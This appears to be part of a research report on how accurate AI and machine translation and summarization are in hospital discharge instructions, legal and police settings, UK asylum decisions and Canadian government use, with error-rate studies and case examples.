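Studies of summaries and edited posts mostly measure how the wording changes, and few track what readers then decide. Research on hospital discharge sheets comes closer to measuring harm because reviewers also judge whether each error could hurt someone. The best evidence comes from emergency departments, where doctors write the instructions quickly and patients have to follow them without a nurse present.

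### Harm per sentence and harm per sheet

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 emergency-department sheets through Google Translate. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English. Two clinicians then judged whether each sentence was accurate and whether any error could cause significant or life-threatening harm. A third clinician settled disagreements. Google translated 92% of the 647 sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Potentially harmful errors appeared in 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%).

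These figures count sentences, but a patient takes home a whole sheet. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a harmful error, and the errors are independent, a sheet of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 20, the probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A hospital could truthfully report that 98% of its translated sentences contain no harmful error, even though about one in three patients receives a sheet with at least one.

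The sheets in the 2019 study were shorter, at 6.5 sentences on average, so the formula gives about 14% for Spanish and 41% for Chinese. The real shares cannot exceed 15% and 50%, since 15 harmful sentences can affect at most 15 of the 100 sheets. They could be much lower if the errors cluster in a few sheets, which seems likely. The odds of a potentially harmful Chinese translation were about three times as high where the English had a spelling or grammar mistake, and a doctor who rushes one sentence probably rushes the next. One doctor wrote "low back stain" instead of "strain". An English reader would have guessed the right word, but both translations described a spot or patch on the patient's back.

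Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, counted errors in both AI and professional translations. They divided 34 sheets from various departments of Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated these into four languages. Other professional translators scored the translations without knowing their source, and pediatricians rescored the doubtful cases. The table shows how many sections and sheets contained an error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

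| Language | AI, sections | AI, sheets | Professional, sections | Professional, sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 24% | 7% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 82% | 14% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 88% | 20% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 97% | 13% | 32% |

Sheets had 4.4 sections on average, so independent errors in 7% of sections would affect about 26% of sheets. The AI's Spanish errors affected nearly that many, 24%. The professionals made as many Spanish errors, but in half as many sheets.

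The rates are high partly because the definition includes errors that would only delay care, such as an unintelligible word in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist. The hospital preferred Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, because its informatics leaders worried that a large language model might invent content. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT would have done on the same sheets.

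### Tests of chatbots

In 2024, Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate with professional translators on 20 standardized sheets about children's conditions. Gotkine (2024) reports in *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* that the tools did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, the rate of clinically significant errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google and 8.3% for professionals. These figures equal 20, 14 and 5 out of 60, so they are probably percentages of ratings, with three reviewers rating each sheet.

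*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) again used real emergency-department sheets and added Russian. Its design, described in *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities* (Farrell, 2025), resembled that of 2019. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated 50 sheets, professionals translated the results back into English, and clinicians looked for errors and potential harm. Both tools got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. An early poster from the project, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong), gave 94.6% for GPT and 89.5% for Google in Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) gives about 89% and 80%, respectively, in Russian.

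Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at no more than 6%, which Kokorelias and colleagues describe as a share of whole sheets. On that reading, the result is much better than the 8% of Chinese sentences in 2019, because 6% of sheets would correspond to slightly under 1% of sentences if the sheets were as long as they were then. But 6% of 50 sheets is only three sheets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

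Two newer studies also report harm per sheet. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, from May 2026, used four short sheets that doctors had adapted from real ones. ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, for 12 translated sheets per tool. One hospital translator for each language scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them. ChatGPT-4 produced no potentially harmful sheets, while Copilot and Google Translate each produced two in Albanian and one in Portuguese. The abstract gives a total of five harmful errors, which does not clearly match these counts. Finding no harmful errors in 12 sheets is weak evidence of safety, since a tool that made one in 22% of sheets would still produce 12 sheets without any about one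 time in 20.

The other study is larger but covers only Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 real sheets, using a prompt they had refined on earlier batches. Two physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed the translations. One reviewer rated one sheet substandard because Claude had translated "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*. Spanish speakers also say *concusión*, and on review the team accepted Claude's version. Since none of the 100 sheets was harmful, the true rate of harmful translations is probably below 3%.

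| Study | Tool | Languages | Harm figure counts | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate | Spanish, Chinese | Sentences | 2%, 8% |
| Gotkine, on the 2024 study | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Haitian Creole | Probably ratings of sheets | 33%, 23% |
| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese, Somali | Sections and sheets | 24% to 97% of sheets |
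| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Spanish, Chinese, Russian | Sheets | At most 6% |
| *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | Albanian, Portuguese, Vietnamese | Sheets | 0, 3 and 3 of 12 |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spanish | Sheets | 0 of 100 |

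The chatbots in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are probably higher than those of current models, at least in widely used languages. The case that errors are mostly harmless looks fairly strong for Spanish but much weaker for Somali or Haitian Creole.

### Near-synonyms and plain failures

An error rate does not show whether a model chose badly between two close words or simply got the sentence wrong. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues classified Google Translate's errors in Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea, in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025). They used 1,000 sentence pairs, half from World Health Organization documents and half from American hospital discharge summaries. Native speakers rated the accuracy and clinical risk of each translation, and a physician who speaks both languages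 checked the ratings. The researchers selected sentences to capture a wide variety of errors, so the share with errors does not estimate how often Google Translate goes wrong in practice.

Their taxonomy has six categories:

- medical terms and procedures
- omissions
- synonyms
- word order and tense
- figurative language
- units of measurement

Most of the "synonyms" are English words with two unrelated meanings, where the system chose the wrong meaning. "Stool", for example, became a small chair, and "discharge" from hospital became a flow of blood. These are not near-synonyms in Edmonds and Hirst's sense, because a chair and a bowel movement share no core meaning, and no competent reader would accept both.

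The table sorts some of the errors by how close the wrong word was to the right one. The first comes from the 2019 study and the rest from Nigatu and colleagues.

| English | What the translation meant | Kind of error | What a patient might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold the kidney medicine" until you speak to the kidney doctor | Keep taking it until then | Near-synonym | Goes on taking a drug that the doctor wanted to pause |
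| The disease "has been progressing" | It has been improving | Near-synonym | Skips the next appointment |
| "Wean down this medication" | Cut off breasts | Wrong sense | Panics, or ignores the sheet |
| "Strict non-weight bearing" | Strict weight bearing | Plain failure | Stands on an injured leg |
| "Oral antibiotics" | Oral insecticide | Plain failure | Refuses the tablets or, at worst, swallows insecticide |
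| Call the doctor above "5 pounds" | Call above 5 kilograms | Plain failure | Calls only after passing 11 pounds |

"Hold" and "keep" are close in meaning in everyday English, but a doctor who says to hold a medicine means that the patient should stop taking it for now. Clinicians rated confusing the two as a life-threatening error in both Spanish and Chinese translations. Years later, according to Farrell, Google still made this error in Russian, translating "hold" as "continue", while GPT-4 translated the instruction correctly. This strongly supports the view that one small word choice can matter. In the concussion case, however, the choice didn't matter because the two Spanish terms were interchangeable.

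However, most of the dangerous errors in Amharic and Tigrinya were plain failures. Most errors that could cause high or life-threatening harm involved medical terms. Omissions were especially likely to be life-threatening, because the missing word could be "not" or the name of a drug. One Amharic translation told the patient to take 500 mg by mouth twice a day for a week, but left out the word "amoxicillin".

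Only someone who can read the English can easily catch errors this large. Some of the absurd ones are probably less dangerous than they look, since hardly anyone would act on an instruction to cut off their breasts. Patients are more likely to follow the reversed instruction about weight bearing because it sounds like something a doctor might say.

Nigatu and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by changing the translator's input. Having a Llama model rephrase the English first fixed the error with pounds by converting the weight to 2.27 kilograms. But it also changed "stump" to "remaining part of your hand", although the original did not say which limb the patient had lost. Translating through Arabic, which is related to both languages, corrected the translation of "progressing". Neither method helped where the system lacked the medical word, so Tigrinya patients would still have read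 "insecticide".

Chatbots may have the same trouble with these languages. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue (2026) had hospital translators review output from ChatGPT and Google Translate without seeing the English original. The translators found nonsensical phrases and invented words in both tools' Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali output. The experiment was small and produced no error rates.

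### How professional translators compare

Professional translation is the usual standard in these studies, but it also contains errors. In Seattle, reviewers found a potentially harmful error in 12% of the professionals' Spanish sheets and 59% of their Chinese ones. Either professional translators make more serious mistakes than hospitals assume, or the reviewers were strict. In both cases, judging an AI system against a perfect translation would understate how well it compares with the service patients now get.

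In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, presented in May 2026, professional interpreters scored 53 real sheets in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, each translated by Google, ChatGPT-4o and a professional. The frequency of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between the three, and the interpreters often mistook the machine translations for professional work.

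The study also found the machines "non-inferior" on most measures, meaning not worse than the professionals by more than a margin set in advance. Its margin was 0.5 on a five-point scale, while Martos and colleagues allowed only 0.2. A tool that scored 0.3 points below the professionals, with little uncertainty, would pass the first test and fail the second. The disagreement about Chinese could come from differences in the tools or the sheets. The margins do not explain it, because the AI in Seattle scored 0.91 points below the professionals for the severity of its errors and would have failed either test.

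Comparing AI with professional translators is also becoming harder. For *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues ordered reference translations of medical summaries from a certified agency and learned that the Arabic version had started as an AI draft. Professional translators commonly work this way, so a study that compares the two may partly be comparing AI translations with corrected AI translations.

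### From potential harm to what patients understand

All these harm figures are reviewers' judgments about what could happen. A reviewer reads "keep taking the medicine" and imagines a patient who does so. A real patient might remember what the doctor said, ask a pharmacist, or never read the sheet. Reviewers can also miss harm, for example when a clumsy but accurate sentence confuses someone who reads poorly. No study seems to have tracked patients after they went home and counted the injuries that translation errors caused.

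The closest thing to an outcome study is a randomized trial in London. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) recruited healthy volunteers who preferred medical information in Bengali or Sylheti. Each read either a Google translation or a professional translation of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. The Google version had 11 critical errors and the professional version had one. One mistranslation turned a statement that the medicine would help kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to kill them.

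The extra errors made no measurable difference to whether readers understood the aim of the treatment, which is to prolong and improve life because the drugs cannot cure the disease. Only 10 of the 61 people who read the Google version and 9 of the 60 who read the professional one understood this.

This is a reason to be cautious about counting errors, but it does not show that the errors were harmless. So few people understood either version of the booklet that a difference would have been hard to detect. On a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure myeloma, 39% of the Google group and 48% of the professional group answered correctly, while guessing would give about 50%. The trial also tested knowledge of only one booklet. A reader can misunderstand the purpose of chemotherapy for many reasons, but a wrong dose on a discharge sheet leads directly to a wrong action.

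A second part of the trial measured how receiving a consent form only in English affected people's understanding. The volunteers went through a simulated consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter, and received a form either in English alone or in English with a professional Bengali translation. Even with an interpreter present, 60% of those with the bilingual form understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 35% of those with the English form.

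*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge sheet in it. At the hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, the share was 3% in late 2023, and a student project raised it to 21% by the following summer. Professional translations commonly take several days, so they arrive after the patient has gone home.

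Khoong described one such patient to Medical Xpress (2019). The patient had a neck injury and left the emergency department with a cervical collar, not understanding that they had to wear it. They later came back carrying the collar and the English sheet, and asked what the sheet said. Because the sheet had not been translated, no reviewer would have recorded a translation error.

None of the emergency-department studies scored an English-only sheet on the same scale as the translations, so they don't show how much harm a hospital prevents by using AI. Potentially harmful errors are rare in Spanish, so an AI translation is probably at least as safe as a sheet the patient can't read. This is much less clear for Somali, because nearly every AI-translated sheet in the Seattle study had errors.

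### The US rule on human review

American law already limits how hospitals may use these tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in healthcare programs that receive federal money, and a regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.201, covers machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the output in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
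- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A discharge sheet with medication instructions would normally meet at least one of these conditions. An appointment reminder might meet none.

The May 2026 emergency-department study still describes human review as a legal requirement, but its citation of the regulation dates from June 2025. The regulation may have changed by late 2026, so a hospital would need to check the current version before relying on it.

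The rule depends on what the text is for, not on measured error rates. Spanish sheets need the same review as Somali ones, even if the model made no harmful errors in 100 Spanish sheets. Kokorelias and colleagues, writing from Canada, propose a looser standard for routine discharge instructions. A clinician or other staff member would verify the translation, with a bilingual check where feasible, and ask patients to repeat the instructions in their own words. Their answers could reveal an error that the reviewer missed, for example if a patient says she will keep taking the kidney medicine when she should stop.

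Correcting an AI translation takes less time than translating from scratch. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), professionals corrected ChatGPT-4o's translations of 20 children's discharge sheets in six languages. Corrections took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for a new translation. In every language, linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the overall quality of the corrected drafts at least as highly as that of translations professionals wrote from scratch. In Armenian, the average score out of five was 2.4 for ChatGPT alone, 3.6 for professionals alone and 3.9 for the corrected drafts.

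The time saved by correcting drafts varied by language, and the Somali results should worry hospitals. Armenian drafts needed so much work that correcting them took about as long as translating from scratch. Somali drafts were also poor, but reviewers spent only 3.9 minutes on each, compared with 21 minutes for a new translation. The corrected Somali versions scored below the professional ones for completeness and fluency, perhaps because the reviewers had left some of the drafts' errors in place.

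## Legal translation and case summaries

In the hospital studies, reviewers imagine what a patient would do with a wrong sentence. The consequences of a word are easier to state in law, because statutes, contracts and court orders attach consequences to particular wording. But researchers have measured far fewer error rates in law than in medicine, and most of the evidence is single cases.

### How a close word changes a legal position

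If a contract says that the seller "shall" replace faulty parts within 30 days, a buyer with a broken machine can sue when the seller refuses. If the translation says "may", the buyer appears to depend on the seller's goodwill. A change in grammar can also affect liability. If "the driver damaged the gate" becomes "the gate was damaged", the text no longer identifies someone who might have to pay.

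*Machine translation and legal terminology* notes that legal terms may be especially prone to ambiguity. *Man v. Machine* (2023), an article in a student law journal, describes the effect on contracts between American and Chinese companies, where a translator may have to choose one reading without the reader learning that there was another. A human translator can ask the lawyers what they meant, but translation software usually returns only one version.

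### A word with two opposite meanings

"Enjoin" can mean to forbid, as when a court enjoins a strike, or to command, as when someone is enjoined to tell the truth. In 2021, researchers used Google Translate to translate a sentence about a court enjoining violence into 109 languages and then back into English. According to Inquirer's *Google translation AI botches legal terms 'enjoin,' 'garnish'*, the court had called for violence in 88 of the back-translations and prohibited it in only 10. The other 11 had different errors.

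This example shows that a competent system can make large errors. The English sentence has only one sensible reading, since courts do not normally order violence, yet most of the results had the opposite meaning.

MultiLingual's *Study Explores Areas of Improvement in Machine Translation* treats 88 as the number of languages in which the translation itself was wrong, but some of the errors could have arisen in the translation back into English. Reuters' *Google translation AI botches legal terms 'enjoin,' 'garnish'* (2021) confirms that the translation into Kannada, an Indian language, implied an order. The 88 failures are also not independent, because the system probably misread the same English word in the same way each time.

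The study gave 15 examples of words that each have two opposite meanings. Another researcher, Abubakar Abid, translated short phrases containing "enjoin" into Turkish and back. In the results, "people" and "Muslims" ordered violence, while the "government" and the "CIA" outlawed it. A few phrases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that the choice between the two meanings depended partly on the subject.

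Current models may do much better with "enjoin". A lawyer can also tell a chatbot which meaning applies. A model will probably follow that instruction more often than models in the 2026 test followed the contradictory definitions, because "forbid" is an established meaning of "enjoin".

### Consent to a police search

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (Murguia, 2018), a federal court in Kansas had to decide whether a driver had agreed to a search through Google Translate. State trooper Ryan Wolting had stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, at about three in the morning. Wolting typed his questions into a laptop. His request to search the car came out as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*

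The Spanish verb *buscar* means to look for something, while *registrar* is the verb for searching the inside of a car. According to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), on the blog The Professional Interpreter, Google Translate translated the Spanish question back into English as "Can I find the car?" Wolting searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

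To use the drugs as evidence, the prosecution had to show that the search was lawful, and it relied on consent. Quartz's *A US court rejected Google Translate as a means of providing consent* reports that when Cruz-Zamora was asked whether he understood, he answered, "No, how?" After more typing, he said, "Ah, okay," and then yes. The court held that the government had not proved unequivocal consent, and it excluded the drugs. As *D.Kan.: Officer's attempt to use Google Translate to get consent to search* notes, the court also refused to apply the good-faith exception, which can allow evidence when an officer reasonably believed that a search was lawful.

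*Buscar* alone does not explain the result, because the two men misunderstood each other repeatedly. The judge thought an officer might reasonably use machine translation to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search. This is close to the view that the risk depends on the use. Prosecutors cited a similar Texas case in which the court had found the consent voluntary.

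Two later Pennsylvania cases ended differently. In the first, a trooper used a translation app, passing a phone back and forth with Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish. The Professional Interpreter reports that the app left some long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but did not use them. In 2021, a state appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence.

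In the second case, a federal court also found that the government had not proved consent. But according to *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, the court upheld the search because American law allows some car searches without consent. The bad translations therefore did not change the outcome.

Court records are a poor guide to how often such misunderstandings happen, because they mostly cover searches that found something. A driver whose search found nothing has no evidence to exclude and little reason to sue, so nobody examines whether that driver understood the question.

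Mistranslation can also lead to an arrest. The Professional Interpreter describes a Palestinian construction worker who in 2017 posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting, roughly "good morning". Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. The translation was plainly wrong, not a choice between near-synonyms. Anyone who read Arabic would have caught the error at once, and the police could have asked someone who did before arresting him.

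### Asylum claims and consistent accounts

People who flee a country often cannot bring much proof, so officials and judges compare what each person said at different times. In a typical result from August 2026, reported in Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British tribunal dismissed the appeal of a 21-year-old supporter of the HDP, a pro-Kurdish party in Turkey, because the inconsistencies in his account were unresolved and, taken together, material.

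Translation can create inconsistencies in a true account. "They arrested me" in a written statement may become "they arrested us" in a translated letter, or an error in converting a date from the Iranian calendar may move an arrest to another month. Suppose a statement and an interview share 20 such details, and translation gets each detail wrong 1% of the time in each account. The chance of at least one error is

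1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

and nearly every such error would make the two accounts disagree.

On the whole, random errors therefore count against the applicant, because they can easily make a consistent story look inconsistent but will hardly ever remove the inconsistencies from a false one. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two accounts are independent. If the same software made the same mistake in both, the accounts would still agree even though both were wrong.

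Errors in one document can also discredit others. In the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2026-000335*, the appellant argued that a judge had wrongly refused to give weight to any of the supporting documents because of limited translation errors in some of them. The argument would be the same whether a person or a machine had made the errors. In another Upper Tribunal appeal, *UI-2025-002531*, a judge noted that no translator had confirmed the accuracy of the documents.

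A tribunal considered a ChatGPT translation in October 2026. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes an appeal by a man who said he belonged to Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood. A witness, YR, had written a letter calling him a distinguished member. It ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format", which the judge recognized as a chatbot's closing remark.

YR first said that his daughter had translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge criticized the appellant's solicitors for filing the letter without noticing the stray sentence.

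The tribunal did not hold that machine translation makes evidence weaker. It recorded that the Home Office's representative had not asked it to give the letter less weight for that reason, given that a person had been involved. He objected that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his political role. Nothing in the passages that Lee quotes indicates that the translation was wrong. The original still existed and someone who knew both languages had compared it with the output, which is roughly how checking should work. Both the daughter and the solicitors missed the sentence that revealed the use of machine translation, but it was added at the end and did not alter what YR had said.

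The Home Office normally expects a translation to carry the translator's name, signature and contact details. *AI vs Home Office approved translations*, by the law firm Clarkslegal, points out that a translator can sign a text that AI produced, perhaps without telling the client. A signature therefore shows who takes responsibility for a translation, but not how carefully they checked it against the original. Clarkslegal also argues that AI often translates routine immigration documents more consistently than inexperienced translators do. That is plausible for documents with a standard format, such as birth certificates and bank statements, but less reassuring for a witness's account of an arrest.

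### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office also uses AI to summarize asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. In a 2024 pilot described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The times come from the caseworkers' own logs, which covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

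Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left something out. For the remaining summaries, the evaluation relies on a survey answered by 26 of 60 caseworkers. Of these, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Six (23%) were not fully confident in its contents. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

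The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions and found no effect on their quality, as a similar proportion passed with and without the tool. None of the 11 caseworkers it interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions. But all of them had worked with summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the pilot tested the tool and the specialists together. The pilot was also too small to check for different outcomes across all groups of applicants.

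Critics focused on the 9%. In Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, Tim Squirrell of the campaign group Foxglove objects to trusting a chatbot whose work "has to be thrown out nearly 10 per cent of the time". In the pilot, however, throwing out that work protected the applicants.

The tool went into general use in April 2026, apparently without this protection. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office has no quality assurance for the summaries and that its experts checked 0.3% of those produced between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed the department's checks.

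| | Pilot in 2024 | General use from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before use | Specialists read every summary | No routine check |
| Share that failed a check | 9% | 22% |
| What became of the failures | Specialists removed them | Caseworkers may have used them |

If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from the pilot, but the experts may have applied a stricter standard, and the Home Office has not published its marking form. A failure could be anything from a missing date to an invented threat, so 22% is not the rate of harmful errors.

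Expert review of 0.3% of summaries is enough to estimate how often they fail, but a given faulty summary has only about a 1 in 330 chance of reaching an expert. Detecting errors in the rest depends on the caseworker.

Ministers also rely on the caseworker. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) describes the tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim. Caseworkers can still check the summary against the transcript, but the pilot measured its savings in the time spent reviewing transcripts. A caseworker who read each transcript as closely as before would catch more errors but save little time.

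Applicants would be well placed to notice mistakes in the summary, but Illingworth points out that they never see it, although they can correct the record of their interview. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI. The group had warned in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that summarizing interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a risk of misinterpretation. A detail may pass from the applicant to an interpreter, then into an English transcript and then into the summary. Comparing the summary with the transcript would reveal only errors made in the last step.

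A legal opinion on the tools questions whether summarizing is merely preparatory, as the European Commission's draft guidelines treat it. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a British immigration-law service, the opinion stresses that the tools create new text for the caseworker to consider rather than simply indexing existing text. This distinction is sound because a caseworker can read a summary instead of the original page, whereas an index, even when it's wrong, still sends them to a page of the original.

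Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) recommends an independent investigation, entry of the Home Office's AI asylum tools in the government's public register of algorithms, and remedies for affected applicants. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that by October the group wanted the Home Office to suspend the tools.

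According to Illingworth, Open Rights Group says the summary tool runs on GPT-4o, although no published government document names the model. In the study of scientific summaries, a version of this 2024 model often broadened claims. A newer model might make fewer errors, but the Home Office would have to test it on asylum interviews to find out.

Another case shows that the cause of an error can be hard to establish. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes the refusal of a Moroccan woman who said that her husband might kill her if she returned. The refusal relied on a government policy note that the judge could not find. AI is a plausible explanation, since models sometimes invent documents, but the missing note does not prove that the Home Office used AI. If a model did invent the note, an error far larger than a change of wording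 got into an official decision.

### Canada's translation tool

Canada uses machine translation across its whole government. Its Translation Bureau has used automation since about 1977, when a system began translating weather alerts, according to a presentation at the Canada School of Public Service. Weather alerts repeat a small stock of phrases, whereas the current tool, GCtranslate, translates whatever civil servants give it.

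By June 2026, GCtranslate had translated over 300 million words, or about 800,000 pages, since its launch in spring 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Professional translators' work came to about 253 million words in fiscal year 2025–2026, according to its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. If GCtranslate changed a duty, a date or a name on one page in 1,000, it would already have produced about 800 pages with such errors.

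The error rate of the government's AI translation tool does not seem to be public. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported in November that the tool had made a large number of errors in its first six months. At the volume it handles, even a very accurate system would make many errors, so the number of complaints is of little use unless we also know how many texts the tool translated and how serious each error was.

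The Canadian government tries to limit the harm from translation errors by treating texts differently according to their impact. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal translation but requires a professional to review high-impact texts, such as those for ministers or the public. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* warns that errors in laws, regulations and contracts could have serious consequences. It describes AI as suitable for informal emails, personal notes and minutes of internal meetings.

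Minutes are the doubtful item on that list. They record who agreed to do what, and months later a manager may use them to show that an employee had a duty to act. If the French version says that she "could" file a report and the English version says that she "had to", a routine document has become evidence without anyone reviewing the translation. The presentation's slide of errors pairs "Bin" with *poubelle*, French for a garbage can. That translation is wrong if Bin is a colleague's name, and Bin might be the person responsible for the report.

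Sorting also depends on having enough professionals to review the important texts. In October 2026, The Canadian Press reported in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that a federal union was protesting cuts at the Bureau. The review rule still applies, but with fewer translators, departments may wait longer or send fewer texts for review.

### What an error rate would require

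No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often current models change the legal effect of the texts they translate. The court cases and the "enjoin" test show that serious errors happen, but not how often. An error rate can be calculated from the Home Office's checks, but they cover summaries in English.

A useful study would have a model translate a random sample of clauses and ask bilingual lawyers which translations changed someone's rights or duties. To show that fewer than one clause in 1,000 has such an error, the lawyers would need to check about 3,000 clauses and find none, because finding no errors in *n* clauses rules out only rates above roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Even at one in 1,000, about 18% of contracts with 200 clauses would contain an error, if the errors were independent. The lawyers would also have to repeat the work for each language, since the hospital results for Spanish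 did not carry over to Somali.

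## Whether people or software catch the shifts

Only someone who knows both languages can check a translation against its source. A patient with a Chinese discharge sheet often can't read the English original, and the doctor who wrote the original often can't read the Chinese. The author of an edited post can check it much more easily, because they can read both versions and know what they meant. Someone who asks for a summary can usually read the source too, but wants the summary to avoid reading it. The Home Office's caseworkers saved time by spending less of it on the interview transcript, where they could have found an error.

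Some errors are visible without the source. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) sorted 333 translation errors that evaluators had reported and found that 325 (98%) seemed detectable from the translation alone. But that count excludes errors that every evaluator missed, and those are probably the ones that read well. For example, someone who read only the translation "Keep taking the kidney medicine until you speak to the kidney doctor" would have no reason to suspect that the original said "hold".

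### Doctors who cannot read the translation

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two aids on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation, and decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. They first did this without help. Then 30 repeated the task with a quality estimate, a label from software that scores a translation without a human version to compare it with. The other 35 repeated it with a back-translation into English, also by Google. Three bilingual doctors had rated the accuracy and clinical risk of every translation.

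The researchers weighted each decision by the doctor's confidence, so that a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. With quality estimates, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6, where 100 would mean always right and fully confident. With back-translation, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6. A hospital choosing by these averages alone would pick the quality estimates, which did worse on the dangerous sentences. The table gives the share of doctors who decided correctly.

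| Subject of the sentence | Risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics to start, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
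| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels explain much of the gap. Of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, the software gave only two its lowest label. It labeled five as keeping most of the source's meaning and two as consistent with the source. The doctors still reported more confidence in the quality estimates (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6). Neither aid helped much with the warning about painkillers, which most doctors in both groups judged wrongly.

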